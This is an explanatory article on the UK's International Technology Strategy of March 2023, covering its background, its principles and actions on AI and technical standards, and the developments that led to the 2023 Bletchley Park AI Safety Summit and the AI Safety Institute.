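# The UK's International Technology Strategy of March 2023

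## Why Britain wrote an international technology strategy, 2021 to March 2023

*The UK's International Technology Strategy* is a policy paper in which the UK Government explained how it would use diplomacy to advance and shape five technologies it regarded as critical: artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms. It was published on 22 March 2023 as command paper CP 810. Two cabinet ministers presented it jointly: James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had created the month before. Writers often credit the paper to Cleverly's department alone, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO).

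The strategy was a command paper, a document that ministers lay before Parliament, formally at the monarch's command. Governments issue many of their policy papers this way. Parliament does not vote a command paper into force as it does a bill, and a strategy in this form creates no legal duties for the government or anyone else. Its importance therefore depends on what officials did afterwards. Most of its promises were older than the paper, and in the accompanying statement, which the UK Parliament published under the same title (2023), ministers called it a "cross-government strategy" for delivering abroad what they had planned for science and technology at home.

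### The Integrated Review and the Future Tech Forum

The background to the strategy begins with the Integrated Review, in which Boris Johnson's government tried to bring foreign, defence, development and trade policy into a single plan. The UK Government published it as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* on 16 March 2021, and related papers soon followed, including a separate command paper on defence a week later (Strachan, 2021). On technology, ministers argued that states were increasingly competing through science, and that the countries with a leading role in critical technologies would also lead in world affairs. They acknowledged that British support for research often fell away before a product reached the market, and that inventions sometimes left the country before the companies behind them had grown.

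The government adopted a scheme called own-collaborate-access to decide where to put its effort. "Own" meant that Britain would lead in a technology from discovery to large-scale manufacture. "Collaborate" meant working with others in a field where Britain had something unique to contribute. "Access" meant acquiring the technology from elsewhere through options, deals and relationships. Ministers intended to apply the scheme first where the social and economic benefit was greatest or a pressing global problem was at stake, and then where Britain could plausibly lead or where relying on suppliers outside its alliances would be too dangerous.

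Quantum computing, one of three case studies in the review, illustrates how this worked. Britain had the researchers, a growing set of companies, and an industry that could make parts these machines need, including specialist lasers and photon detectors. So the government proposed to build up a domestic quantum computing sector with grants, contracts for prototypes and a National Quantum Computing Centre, which looks like "own". It also promised to support links with the international quantum community, which looks like "collaborate". Ministers did not label the case, and they had said that owning a technology always involves some collaboration and access. The scheme therefore served more as a list of questions to ask about each technology than as a rule for sorting them.

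Two of its three routes depend on other countries, so industrial policy became foreign policy. The UK Government called international partnerships essential to the scheme and announced a Technology Envoy to the United States, a senior diplomat who would deal with Silicon Valley. It also said its embassies should do more "regulatory diplomacy", "S&T diplomacy" (for science and technology) and "cyber diplomacy". Two years later, the strategy included all three among its six levers.

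Britain held the presidency of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, in 2021 and used it to try some of this out. The UK G7 Presidency (2021) reported in a closing statement that members had set up a contact group on digital technical standards, the agreed specifications for building, testing or describing a technology. As part of the presidency, the government also hosted the Future Tech Forum at London's Science Museum on 29 and 30 November 2021. According to the chair's statement, *Future Tech Forum* (2021), representatives of more than 20 "like-minded" democracies met innovators and technology companies to discuss how public policy could get ahead of the next generation of technology.

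Participants at the Future Tech Forum, held exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, talked mostly about health and climate. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which then handled digital policy, counted 200 participants in its *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report* and described AI mainly as a tool for tasks such as diagnosing cancer earlier or timing the charging of electric cars.

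The government's plans for what would follow are less clear. In December 2021 it called the event "inaugural" and spoke of similar future meetings. But in its 2022 report, DCMS described the event as "designed as a one-off event" and said the discussion would continue through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. That handover led to one of the strategy's ten actions, the promise to champion an OECD Global Forum on Technology.

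### Pressure from Parliament

Members of Parliament were meanwhile asking whether the foreign ministry, the FCDO, was capable of any of this work. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party body that scrutinises the ministry, opened an inquiry on 8 March 2021, eight days before the Integrated Review appeared. The inquiry led to the 2022 report *Encoding values*.

On 1 March 2022, Amanda Milling, a Foreign Office minister, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that the government would "shortly" publish an international technology strategy (transcript published as *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy*, 2022). The government published it nearly thirteen months later. Britain changed prime minister twice in the autumn of 2022, which may account for some of the delay, though ministers gave no reason for it in the strategy. Milling had tied the coming paper to a "network of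 liberty", a phrase of the then Foreign Secretary, Liz Truss, but in the finished version ministers wrote of "like-minded partners".

When asked what was going badly, Chris Jones, an FCDO director, said that technical and scientific expertise was scarce across the whole government and that officials struggled to put it where it was most needed. He added that the FCDO was very rarely responsible for technology policy and usually presented domestic departments' decisions abroad. This division of responsibility partly explains why two departments presented the strategy. Charlotte Watts, the FCDO's chief scientific adviser, was more positive about capability. She cited, among other things, a Science and Innovation Network of 200 staff across 40 posts, which the FCDO ran jointly with the business ministry.

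Stewart McDonald, a Scottish MP, asked whether Britain was a serious player beside the United States, China and the European Union. Milling replied that Britain should lead in the fields where it was strong and work with partners in the rest, which applied the own-collaborate-access approach to rule-making. Her officials then listed Britain's strengths as quantum, AI and engineering biology, the three fields the government had used as case studies in 2021.

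In the summary of its report *Encoding values*, dated 8 July 2022, the Foreign Affairs Committee called the government's response to emerging technologies "incoherent and muted". It complained that authoritarian states, especially Russia and China, were trying to rewrite the rules of technology through the bodies that set technical standards, while Britain had no strategy for global technology governance and no clear position on standards or on regulating companies. The MPs thought that Britain risked becoming a "rule-taker" and was missing from talks on technology between the United States and the EU. They wanted a minister with clear responsibility for the subject and a dialogue with "digital deciders" such as India and Brazil, countries that might otherwise move towards authoritarian models.

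The government replied on 24 October 2022. According to the Foreign Affairs Committee (2022), it agreed to a Technology Centre of Expertise, more Tech Envoys, and an exchange programme between the FCDO and technology companies. Alicia Kearns, the committee's new chair, welcomed these but noted that the committee was still waiting for the strategy. All three went into the strategy five months later, the first two as headline actions and the exchange as a programme of secondments. The demand for a responsible minister was not met, since the strategy names nobody in particular as answerable for delivery. It mentions India once, as the site of a hub for recruiting talent, and Brazil once, in an aid programme for internet access and digital skills.

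### Five technologies out of more than fifty

Johnson had said that he wanted Britain to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. In August 2022 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published a report whose title asked whether the phrase was "more than a slogan". The committee warned that it would be only a slogan unless ministers defined what they wanted and planned how to achieve it. The government published its reply, *Government response to "Science and technology superpower"* (2023), seven months later, on 6 March 2023.

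On the same day, DSIT published *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023), a ten-strand plan to 2030 that looks like the more substantial answer. The trade association techUK welcomed it in *The Government's Science and Technology Framework is a welcome step* (2023) and said in the headline that action now had to follow.

The first of the ten strands was the choice of critical technologies. DSIT said the government had assessed more than fifty candidates against eight criteria. Three criteria concerned the fields a technology might serve: the environment, health and the life sciences, and the digital economy. Two concerned security, namely defence and national security, and resilience to threats. The other three were market potential, international comparison and whether the technology was "foundational".

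This produced the list of five technologies that the strategy adopted a fortnight later. The National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet committee under the prime minister, was to review the list every year, with a high bar for major changes.

DSIT called the method "robust and repeatable", but outsiders cannot repeat it because the department published neither the list of candidates nor their scores, and gave no weights for the criteria. Weights matter because a technology may do a great deal for health and very little for defence. Officials wrote that the scoring had "informed" their choice, so political judgement may also have played a part, though how large a part is unknown. The choices were unsurprising. Three of the five technologies had been case studies in the 2021 review, in which ministers had also identified microprocessors and new forms of data transmission as vital to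 cyber power.

On 13 March, a week after the framework, the government published the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the 2021 review. The Refresh mattered to the technology strategy mainly because it made the five technologies DSIT had chosen for the framework, along with the data that enables them, priorities of foreign and security policy. It also restated the aims of gaining strategic advantage through science and building resilience against growing competition. The strategy followed nine days later as the international arm of both papers.

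### The strategy's design

The UK Government built the strategy in four layers, with four principles at the top. Technology should be *open*, supporting personal freedom, democratic values and the flow of ideas, data and trade. It should be *responsible*, or consistent with human rights, the rule of law and sustainable growth. *Secure* covers safety by design and protection against threats to national security and the theft of intellectual property, and *resilient* covers reliability, public trust and proportionate controls on sensitive technology. Openness and security sometimes conflict. Ministers addressed this in the passages on international collaboration, where they relied on the formula that it should be as open as possible and as secure as necessary.

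Six strategic priorities come next: the five technologies together with data; international partnerships; governance and regulation based on British values; technology investment and expertise for developing countries; growth at home; and the protection of security interests. Under these the government set ten priority actions, here in shortened form:

1. Use diplomacy to support the Science and Technology Framework, and write a cross-government implementation plan.
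2. Build the four principles into the government's other technology strategies and partnerships.
3. Create the Technology Centre of Expertise for developing countries.
4. Appoint more Tech Envoys and train diplomats in technology.
5. Shape the global governance of technology, including through the OECD forum.
6. Establish a prioritised set of technology partnerships with other countries.
7. Use Britain's seat on the council of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, and go on shaping technical standards.
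8. Fund research on global challenges through the FCDO.
9. Coordinate work on technology exports and inward investment.
10. Promote British technology through embassies and high commissions.

The last layer is a set of six levers, which are kinds of diplomacy: science and technology, regulatory, cyber, trade, defence and development.

An outsider could check some of the strategy's actions, for example by finding out whether the Centre of Expertise exists or how many envoys there are. But it is hard to imagine what failure would look like for the second or tenth action.

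The strategy had no budget of its own. The sums it mentions were for programmes and deals already under way, such as a £12 million research agreement on decommissioning nuclear plants, signed with Japan in 2021. Cleverly wrote in his foreword that the government was investing in expertise across its overseas network, but gave no figure. For research links abroad, ministers pointed to the International Science Partnerships Fund. The fund dated from December 2022, and DSIT had put it at £119 million in the framework.

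The strategy contains few deadlines. Its general vision runs to 2030, but none of the ten actions has a date. Elsewhere in the text, the government gave a month for two commitments, a marketing campaign on the American West Coast in March 2023 and an investment summit that October, and both were already in the framework. The law firm Wiggin reported in a summary of the launch that the first pilots of the Technology Centre of Expertise would run later in 2023, but the strategy does not include that timing. Ministers promised the implementation plan without saying when it would be ready or whether they would publish it. They also promised to keep their actions under review but did not say how often, whereas DSIT had committed in the framework to publish a progress report by the end of 2023.

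The strategy's only measure of success, which also comes from the framework, is that by 2030 the government's own polling would show that people see Britain as one of the top three science and technology nations in the world and the leader in Europe. This measures the reputation of British science as a whole, so a good or bad result would be little help in judging whether the envoys, the partnerships or the work on standards had achieved anything.

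## What the March 2023 text said about AI and international standards

The *International Technology Strategy* discussed AI mainly in section 2.1.1, on the technology itself, section 2.3, on governance and standards, and section 2.6, on security. It said that no definition of AI has wide agreement and used one from the UK government's *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, which describes AI as machines that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", especially when they learn from data how to do so.

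A definition of AI based on tasks that normally require human intelligence would be hard for a regulator to apply, because those tasks change as machines improve. Ministers therefore also described AI by two characteristics, "adaptivity" and "autonomy". The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) had set out the reasoning the previous summer.

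Adaptivity makes AI hard to explain. Developers train a system on data instead of writing every rule, and it then acts on patterns that people cannot easily see. If such a system turns down a loan application, the bank may have no written rule to point to. Autonomy makes it hard to hold anyone responsible, because the system can act without a person's express intention or continuing control. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave the example of a self-driving car, where people might dispute who was liable for an accident. The department wanted legal responsibility always to rest with an identifiable person or company. But the UK government said in its AI regulation white paper of 29 March 2023, a week after the strategy, that it was too soon to decide how liability should be shared among the businesses that build and use a system.

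Open Rights Group's *ORG response to AI policy paper* (2022) argued that the government had misunderstood explainability and autonomy. It also objected that the government's proposed fairness principle lacked the OECD's references to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. Ministers used this language freely in the strategy when describing the international agreements and standards they wanted. But in the white paper they did not name human rights in the principles for British regulators, arguing that regulators already had to follow existing law. That is a reasonable legal argument, but it meant Britain was asking for more explicit wording internationally than it used in its own principles.

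### Principles and priorities for AI

The strategy gave its four general principles more specific meanings for AI. *Open* meant international rules that support innovation and work across borders, and opposition to the use of AI for authoritarian ends. *Responsible* meant seeking standards with practical guidance on algorithmic bias, diversity in the AI workforce, safety, privacy and misuse that violates human rights. *Secure* meant protecting intellectual property and expertise, using AI in cyber security, and defending against cyber threats from AI. *Resilient* was a promise to assess current and emerging risks and to develop an early response with "key allies", industry and academics.

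The UK Government then listed five international priorities for AI, here shortened:

1. Deliver the National AI Strategy, with governance that encourages responsible innovation and investment and protects British security and values.
2. Deliver the Defence AI Strategy, including its work to promote safe and responsible AI internationally in support of defence objectives.
3. Promote technical standards and assurance, meaning ways of checking that an AI system is trustworthy, partly through the UK's AI Standards Hub.
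4. Play a leading role on AI in the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN, and do more with multi-stakeholder groups such as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).
5. Initiate an "inclusive international dialogue" on current and future risks from AI, for example from general AI systems.

The first two priorities are promises to carry out strategies the government had already published, and the third and fourth mostly continue existing work. Only the fifth commits Britain to starting something new. Ministers added there that they wanted to work with others to steer AI, as a dual-use technology (one with both civil and military uses), in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". They never explained what "peaceful" meant, but it presumably did not rule out military use, since they had promised under the second priority to use AI for defence.

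### General AI systems and existential risk

The fifth priority is one of several short passages about more advanced AI. Earlier in the same section, ministers promised "a proactive approach to AI safety and existential risks". Existential risks usually means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Ministers also promised to pursue "a common global cause" on the emergence of general AI systems, which they said would bring challenges "well beyond" those of existing AI. In section 2.6, they briefly named "generalised AI systems", quantum communications and biosecurity as developments to monitor.

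The International Technology Strategy does not define general AI systems. The term may refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, or to something closer to the large language models then coming into wide use. The wording suggests a technology still to come, since the strategy refers to its "emergence" and the challenges it "would" bring. The white paper uses a different term, "foundation models", for the adaptable models that companies were already selling.

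Much of this language came from the UK government's 2021 National AI Strategy. That strategy said the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". A non-aligned system does not behave as people want it to. The phrase "peaceful, human-aligned direction" and the concern with "autonomous and adaptive systems" also come from the 2021 text.

In 2023 ministers promised to raise long-term AI risks with other governments. Their 2021 plans for this work had involved only people in Britain. The Office for AI, a government unit, was to coordinate assessments across departments, and officials were to work with national security staff, defence and leading researchers on preventing "catastrophic risks". The 2023 strategy also called the risks "existential", a stronger word than "catastrophic" because the world can recover from a catastrophe.

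The strategy gave that word little emphasis, though. It comes at the end of a sentence about "supercharging" British strength in AI, and ministers attached no separate action to it. A week later, in the white paper, the UK government classed existential risk from AGI as "high impact but low probability" and proposed that a central team monitor it along with other risks. It also thought specific regulatory action on foundation models would be premature. The passage in the strategy was also easy for journalists to miss. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches international tech strategy as tool of diplomacy* quoted at some length from the paragraph that contains the word, but only the part about Britain's "thriving AI ecosystem" and research partnerships.

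### Why a foreign ministry cares who writes standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, and most of the people who write them are engineers. Diplomats take an interest because a standard can settle questions that are partly political. For example, a committee agreeing on a test for facial recognition software has to decide which errors count, how many are acceptable, and whether the software must perform equally well on different groups of people. Companies whose products already pass the test have an advantage, and a country without its own testing laboratories may adopt the whole standard because that is cheaper than writing one.

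The International Technology Strategy gave a similar reason in section 2.3. It said that states and companies were using standards to promote their own interests, and that "those who do not share our values" might end up shaping key technologies. Ministers also had a commercial motive, since common standards make it easier for a firm to sell the same product in several countries.

Britain also had its own strong interest in what AI standards contained, because it planned to rely on them in regulating AI. The EU was preparing a law on AI, while the UK government said in the white paper that it was not proposing new legal requirements. Existing regulators would apply general principles, and standards would supply much of the practical detail. The government suggested that regulators could encourage firms to adopt standards in three layers. The first layer was general standards, such as those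 for managing risk. The second was standards on particular problems such as bias, which the financial regulator might promote for credit scoring and the equality regulator for recruitment. The third was sector-specific standards.

The organisations that write international standards differ in who can take part and vote. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), governments are the full members and only they vote at its main conferences, although companies can join and contribute drafts. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies or committees. These nominate experts, many from industry, who draft the text in committees before the national members vote on it. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is independent of government, represents Britain in both. The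 Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and individuals and companies take part directly in its standards work.

The contrast between organisations run by governments and those run by experts is useful but slightly too simple. ISO decisions also depend on votes by national bodies, some of which, including China's, are state agencies. Still, a government that wants control over standards can generally get it more easily in the ITU. This helps to explain why British ministers, who favoured the multi-stakeholder model, cared about both kinds of organisation.

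The ITU Council, where Britain had won a seat, oversees the organisation between its four-yearly conferences and does not draft standards. A seat gives a government some say over budgets and priorities, but the government still needs people in the technical groups to change the wording of a standard.

### How a British text becomes an international standard

Ministers' main instrument for AI standards was the AI Standards Hub, a partnership between BSI, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI) and the National Physical Laboratory, with support from DSIT. The Hub keeps a searchable database of standards, brings people together, trains them to take part in committees and publishes research, but it does not write standards. It pays particular attention to small companies and civil society groups, which seldom have staff to spare for standards meetings. In Oxford Information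 Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023), nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the British AI community to engage with standards and influence them. That is encouraging, but it measures opinion and does not show that any standard changed.

A later standard on the cyber security of AI began as a voluntary British code of practice. DSIT wrote the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and consulted on it internationally in 2024. When DSIT published the code, it said it would submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis of a global standard. Britain was well placed at ETSI because it had started the institute's group on securing AI by 2021.

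ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) described it as indistinguishable from the British code at first glance, with the same 13 principles and five phases of an AI system's life. ETSI acknowledged that the specification was based on guidance written by DSIT and the NCSC.

The specification then needed wider approval to become a European Standard. National standards organisations voted for it, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, and ETSI released the result as EN 304 223 in December 2025. techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the government would soon update its code to match. Britain had influenced the standard and had now agreed to follow it, although it no longer controlled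 the text. The Hub played a modest part by explaining the standard and the approval process to potential users.

A standard like this has practical effect only when someone requires it. The simplest way to do this is by contract, with a hospital or bank making compliance a condition of buying an AI system. The buyer then needs assurance, a way to check that the seller complies. For example, auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and BSI has certified businesses including KPMG Australia. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the auditors (ISO, 2025). In Britain the national accreditation body can assess whether certifiers are competent, so a customer does not have to take the company's or the auditor's word for it.

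Standards can enter law in a similar way. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport noted in 2022 that governments can "designate" a standard as a way of showing legal compliance. If Parliament required a product to be safe, for instance, a manufacturer could comply by following the designated standard. It could usually prove safety in another way, but most firms would find the standard easier. Regulators can also refer to standards in guidance, which has less legal force but may still change what companies do.

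### The forums

Section 2.3 of the International Technology Strategy names many international organisations besides standards bodies, and the UK government's white paper gives more detail about several of them. The table covers those most relevant to AI.

| Forum | What it is | What Britain wanted from it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | A body with a set of agreed AI principles | Help in putting the principles into practice and sharing experience |
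| OECD Global Forum on Technology | A new forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Early discussion of how to govern future technologies |
| Council of Europe | A human rights organisation separate from the EU | A convention on AI to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| G7 | A group chaired by Japan in 2023 | Compatible regulation, freer movement of data and coordination on digital standards |
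| UN | Nearly all the world's states, with agencies including the ITU and UNESCO | Wider internet access, a continued role for non-governmental groups and practical tools for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| GPAI | A partnership of 29 countries and outside experts, launched in 2020 to work only on AI | More influence over how countries use AI, and applied research |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | A politically binding export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods | Coverage of more dual-use technologies and participation by more countries |

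The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty that would bind the states ratifying it, whereas the OECD and GPAI could produce principles, evidence and advice. Britain had put modest sums into GPAI, including £1.2 million announced in 2022 for a project on sharing climate-related data.

Wassenaar was the forum most directly concerned with keeping dangerous technology from those who would misuse it. But its members decide by consensus and Russia is one of them, so it was an unpromising place to agree new controls after the invasion of Ukraine, a difficulty the International Technology Strategy does not discuss. In section 2.6, ministers also promised to consult businesses on expanding Britain's own export controls.

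The strategy also does not specify which forum, if any, would host the dialogue on general AI systems. It gives no date or list of participants, and none of the organisations in the table had been set up to host such a dialogue.

### The "free world" and the inclusive dialogue

In his foreword, Cleverly wrote that Britain would work with allies to ensure that global technology standards were "shaped by the free world". In a statement to Parliament on the day of publication, ministers said that competition between authoritarian and liberal values would "define how technologies shape our future". But they wanted dialogue on the risks of AI to be inclusive, and addressing those risks to be a global cause.

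The International Technology Strategy does not mention China or Russia. It refers to "authoritarian regimes", "hostile states" and "adversaries" without naming them. This was a diplomatic choice, since the government had named China in the National AI Strategy. According to Computer Weekly, the government also named China in the statement announcing the new strategy, but only to say that Britain's technology sector ranked behind those of the United States and China.

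The omission leaves the meaning of "inclusive" uncertain. Elsewhere in the strategy, the word often refers to including developing countries or giving companies and civil society a voice. Ministers may have meant only that here. Of the four forums they named in their AI priorities, China belonged only to the UN, and under the resilience principle they planned to prepare their response to AI risks with "key allies". But the phrase "common global cause" suggests including China, as one of the two leading AI powers.

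There is a good case for competing with rivals over AI standards while also talking to them. A standard for facial recognition or data access can reflect a view of how much power the state should have over its citizens, and democracies have no obligation to compromise with governments that disagree. But a serious accident with a highly capable AI system could cause harm across borders, whatever the values of the country where it began. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warned that rapid progress in general-purpose AI might make its full range of risks impossible to predict. If so, each government has reason to want warnings and safety research from the others. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear testing even though they competed throughout the Cold War.

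A government article published by PoliticsHome before the Bletchley summit openly argued for a conversation that included "some countries with whom we have profound differences".

The two aims are harder to separate in safety testing. Governments that agree a general AI system could be dangerous will soon want a way to test for the danger, and a widely accepted test is a technical standard. Britain would then have to decide whether rivals could help write it. Rivals would have less reason to use a standard they had no part in writing, but if they took part, the free world would no longer be shaping it alone. The strategy does not resolve this dilemma.

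## From the strategy to the Bletchley summit, March to November 2023

On 14 March 2023, eight days before the government published the strategy, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model much more capable than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Ministers had been promising the strategy for a year, so officials had probably drafted most of it before they could try GPT-4, although they could have added the lines on general AI systems late. The International Technology Strategy names neither GPT-4 nor ChatGPT, and mentions chatbots only as something people already used in daily life, like navigation apps. The white paper on AI regulation followed a week later. Ministers did not propose a summit in either paper, but the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced one by early June.

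### From a taskforce to a summit

In April the government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies and chaired a government research agency, helped design it on the pattern of Britain's Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to a profile in TIME. At first, ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt the new models as well as work on safety.

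The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, and Verdict listed Sunak among those who called there for "guardrails" on advanced AI. The leaders also started the Hiroshima AI Process, in which their ministers would discuss generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) by the end of the year. Japan led the process, and China did not take part.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They said in a joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* called this the first time the Prime Minister had publicly acknowledged such a threat. That may be true of Sunak himself, but two of his cabinet ministers had referred to "existential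 risks" in a command paper two months earlier.

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economy to the risks of AI. He invited them to a summit that Britain was planning for November, and each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. The article also reports that he asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that declaration on 30 May, after the meeting. Either Sunak knew of it in advance or TIME's sources combined two conversations.

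Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before he met President Biden at the White House. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* gave only recent reasons for it: the experts' warning of the previous week, the G7's discussions in Hiroshima and the talks with the companies. It said the summit would build on work at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, all forums in which ministers had promised in March to be active, but it did not mention the strategy. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that Sunak also wanted a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Neither idea appeared in the strategy or resulted from the summit. Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought that claims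 of an existential threat had "jolted" Sunak into action and that he had had little success in Washington.

On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. His officials still had to find out what this meant. According to TIME, they asked for the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run their tests through a chat interface. Officials also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests.

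Ministers had promised in the strategy to build "stronger links" with technology companies, and they planned to do so through secondments and Tech Envoys. Downing Street made a different kind of request, for access to unreleased models.

### Cleverly at the Security Council

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023, and on 18 July James Cleverly chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI. The UN's summary of the session, *Artificial Intelligence*, includes a warning from Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. China's representative called for safe, fair and inclusive AI development. The remarks were broad, but they suggested that China would at least discuss the subject.

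In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly told members that Britain's vision rested on "4 irreducible principles". These were the strategy's four principles, reworded for AI, though he did not name the strategy. Turning to the autumn summit, he said that Britain had to involve "the widest coalition of international actors". In June, Sunak had stressed like-minded allies. Cleverly's phrase was closer to the "inclusive" dialogue promised in March, but he may have chosen it to suit a council that included China and Russia.

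His officials did name the strategy that day, in the background notes to the UK government's press release *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*. They announced the summit's purpose and the taskforce's work in the main text, and did not suggest that the summit had grown out of the strategy. The foreign ministry continued to use the strategy's language in its own work. British diplomats repeated the four principles in the UK government's *We must continue to work together to ensure safe and responsible AI*, a statement to the Security Council that dealt partly with disinformation before the 2024 elections.

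### Five objectives and the invitation to China

On 4 September, as Michelle Donelan opened formal talks with other countries, the UK government published five objectives for the summit. In shortened form they were:

1. A shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need for action.
2. A process for continuing international collaboration.
3. Measures that individual organisations should take to increase safety.
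4. Areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models and new standards.
5. Examples of how safe AI can do good around the world.

In March, ministers had written of general AI systems as something still to emerge. The new term, "frontier AI", covered the most advanced models that companies already had, as well as their successors. It suited a summit better because a government can ask to test an existing model. The summit's fourth objective also kept a little of the strategy's interest in standards.

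Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, led the talks with governments and companies. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* calls them the Prime Minister's Representatives.

China's invitation to the summit was the most disputed. Cleverly defended it in September, arguing that Britain could not protect its own public from AI risks if it excluded a leading AI country. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, made a similar case on 26 October, saying that a serious AI strategy required Britain to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Both arguments rested on the risk being shared, since harm from a dangerous model built by a Chinese company might spread beyond China. A statement on shared risks would also mean less without one of the two countries doing most to create them.

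Some Conservatives wanted China's invitation withdrawn, and Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to Sunak to ask for this. She argued that Beijing saw AI as an instrument of state control and national security, that nobody could trust it to keep its agreements, and that Britain should be working with its allies. Critics could also have quoted the strategy, in which Cleverly had written that the free world should shape technology standards.

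The critics' point about trust would have been a very strong objection to a treaty that depended on China's word, or to sharing the details of safety tests. It was a weaker one to a general statement about risk, from which China could gain little but prestige. The organisers in effect separated the two, as China joined the declaration on the first day but was not among the governments that agreed on model testing on the second.

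### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

In October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of causing "catastrophic harm". In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), agreed on 1 November, governments used the same adjective, recognising a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. They named cyber security and biotechnology as areas of special concern and referred to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They did not use the word "existential", which British ministers had used in March.

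Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration:

- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Middle East and Türkiye:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea

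New Zealand joined in October 2024. The list was much wider than the G7 and included India and Brazil, the two "digital deciders" that the Foreign Affairs Committee had wanted Britain to court.

The declaration was not binding. In it, governments resolved to identify risks together using shared evidence and to develop their own safety policies, which they accepted might differ by country. They also agreed to support a research network and to meet again in 2024.

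The second day's agreement was narrower and more practical. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU joined companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta in recognising the need to work together on testing. All ten were British allies or close partners. The strategy had left open whether rivals should help to write safety tests, and this arrangement left them out for the time being. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that the companies would give governments early access to their systems but that there were few details.

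Sunak had also proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. As a result, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was commissioned to chair a "State of the Science" report with help from an international advisory panel.

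### The AI Safety Institute

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, after announcing it in his October speech. The institute was the April taskforce made permanent, with the same chair, the investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers had already renamed the taskforce after frontier AI, and its work had moved from adopting the technology towards safety. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would test new models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. It would also do basic safety research and share information. It had priority access to a new supercomputer and agreements to work with the United States and Singapore.

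Sunak justified the institute by saying that only the companies were testing their models and that they should not be "marking their own homework". He said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it was hard to write sensible laws for something people did not yet fully understand. The institute therefore had no legal power to demand a model or delay its release, and it relied on companies continuing to cooperate.

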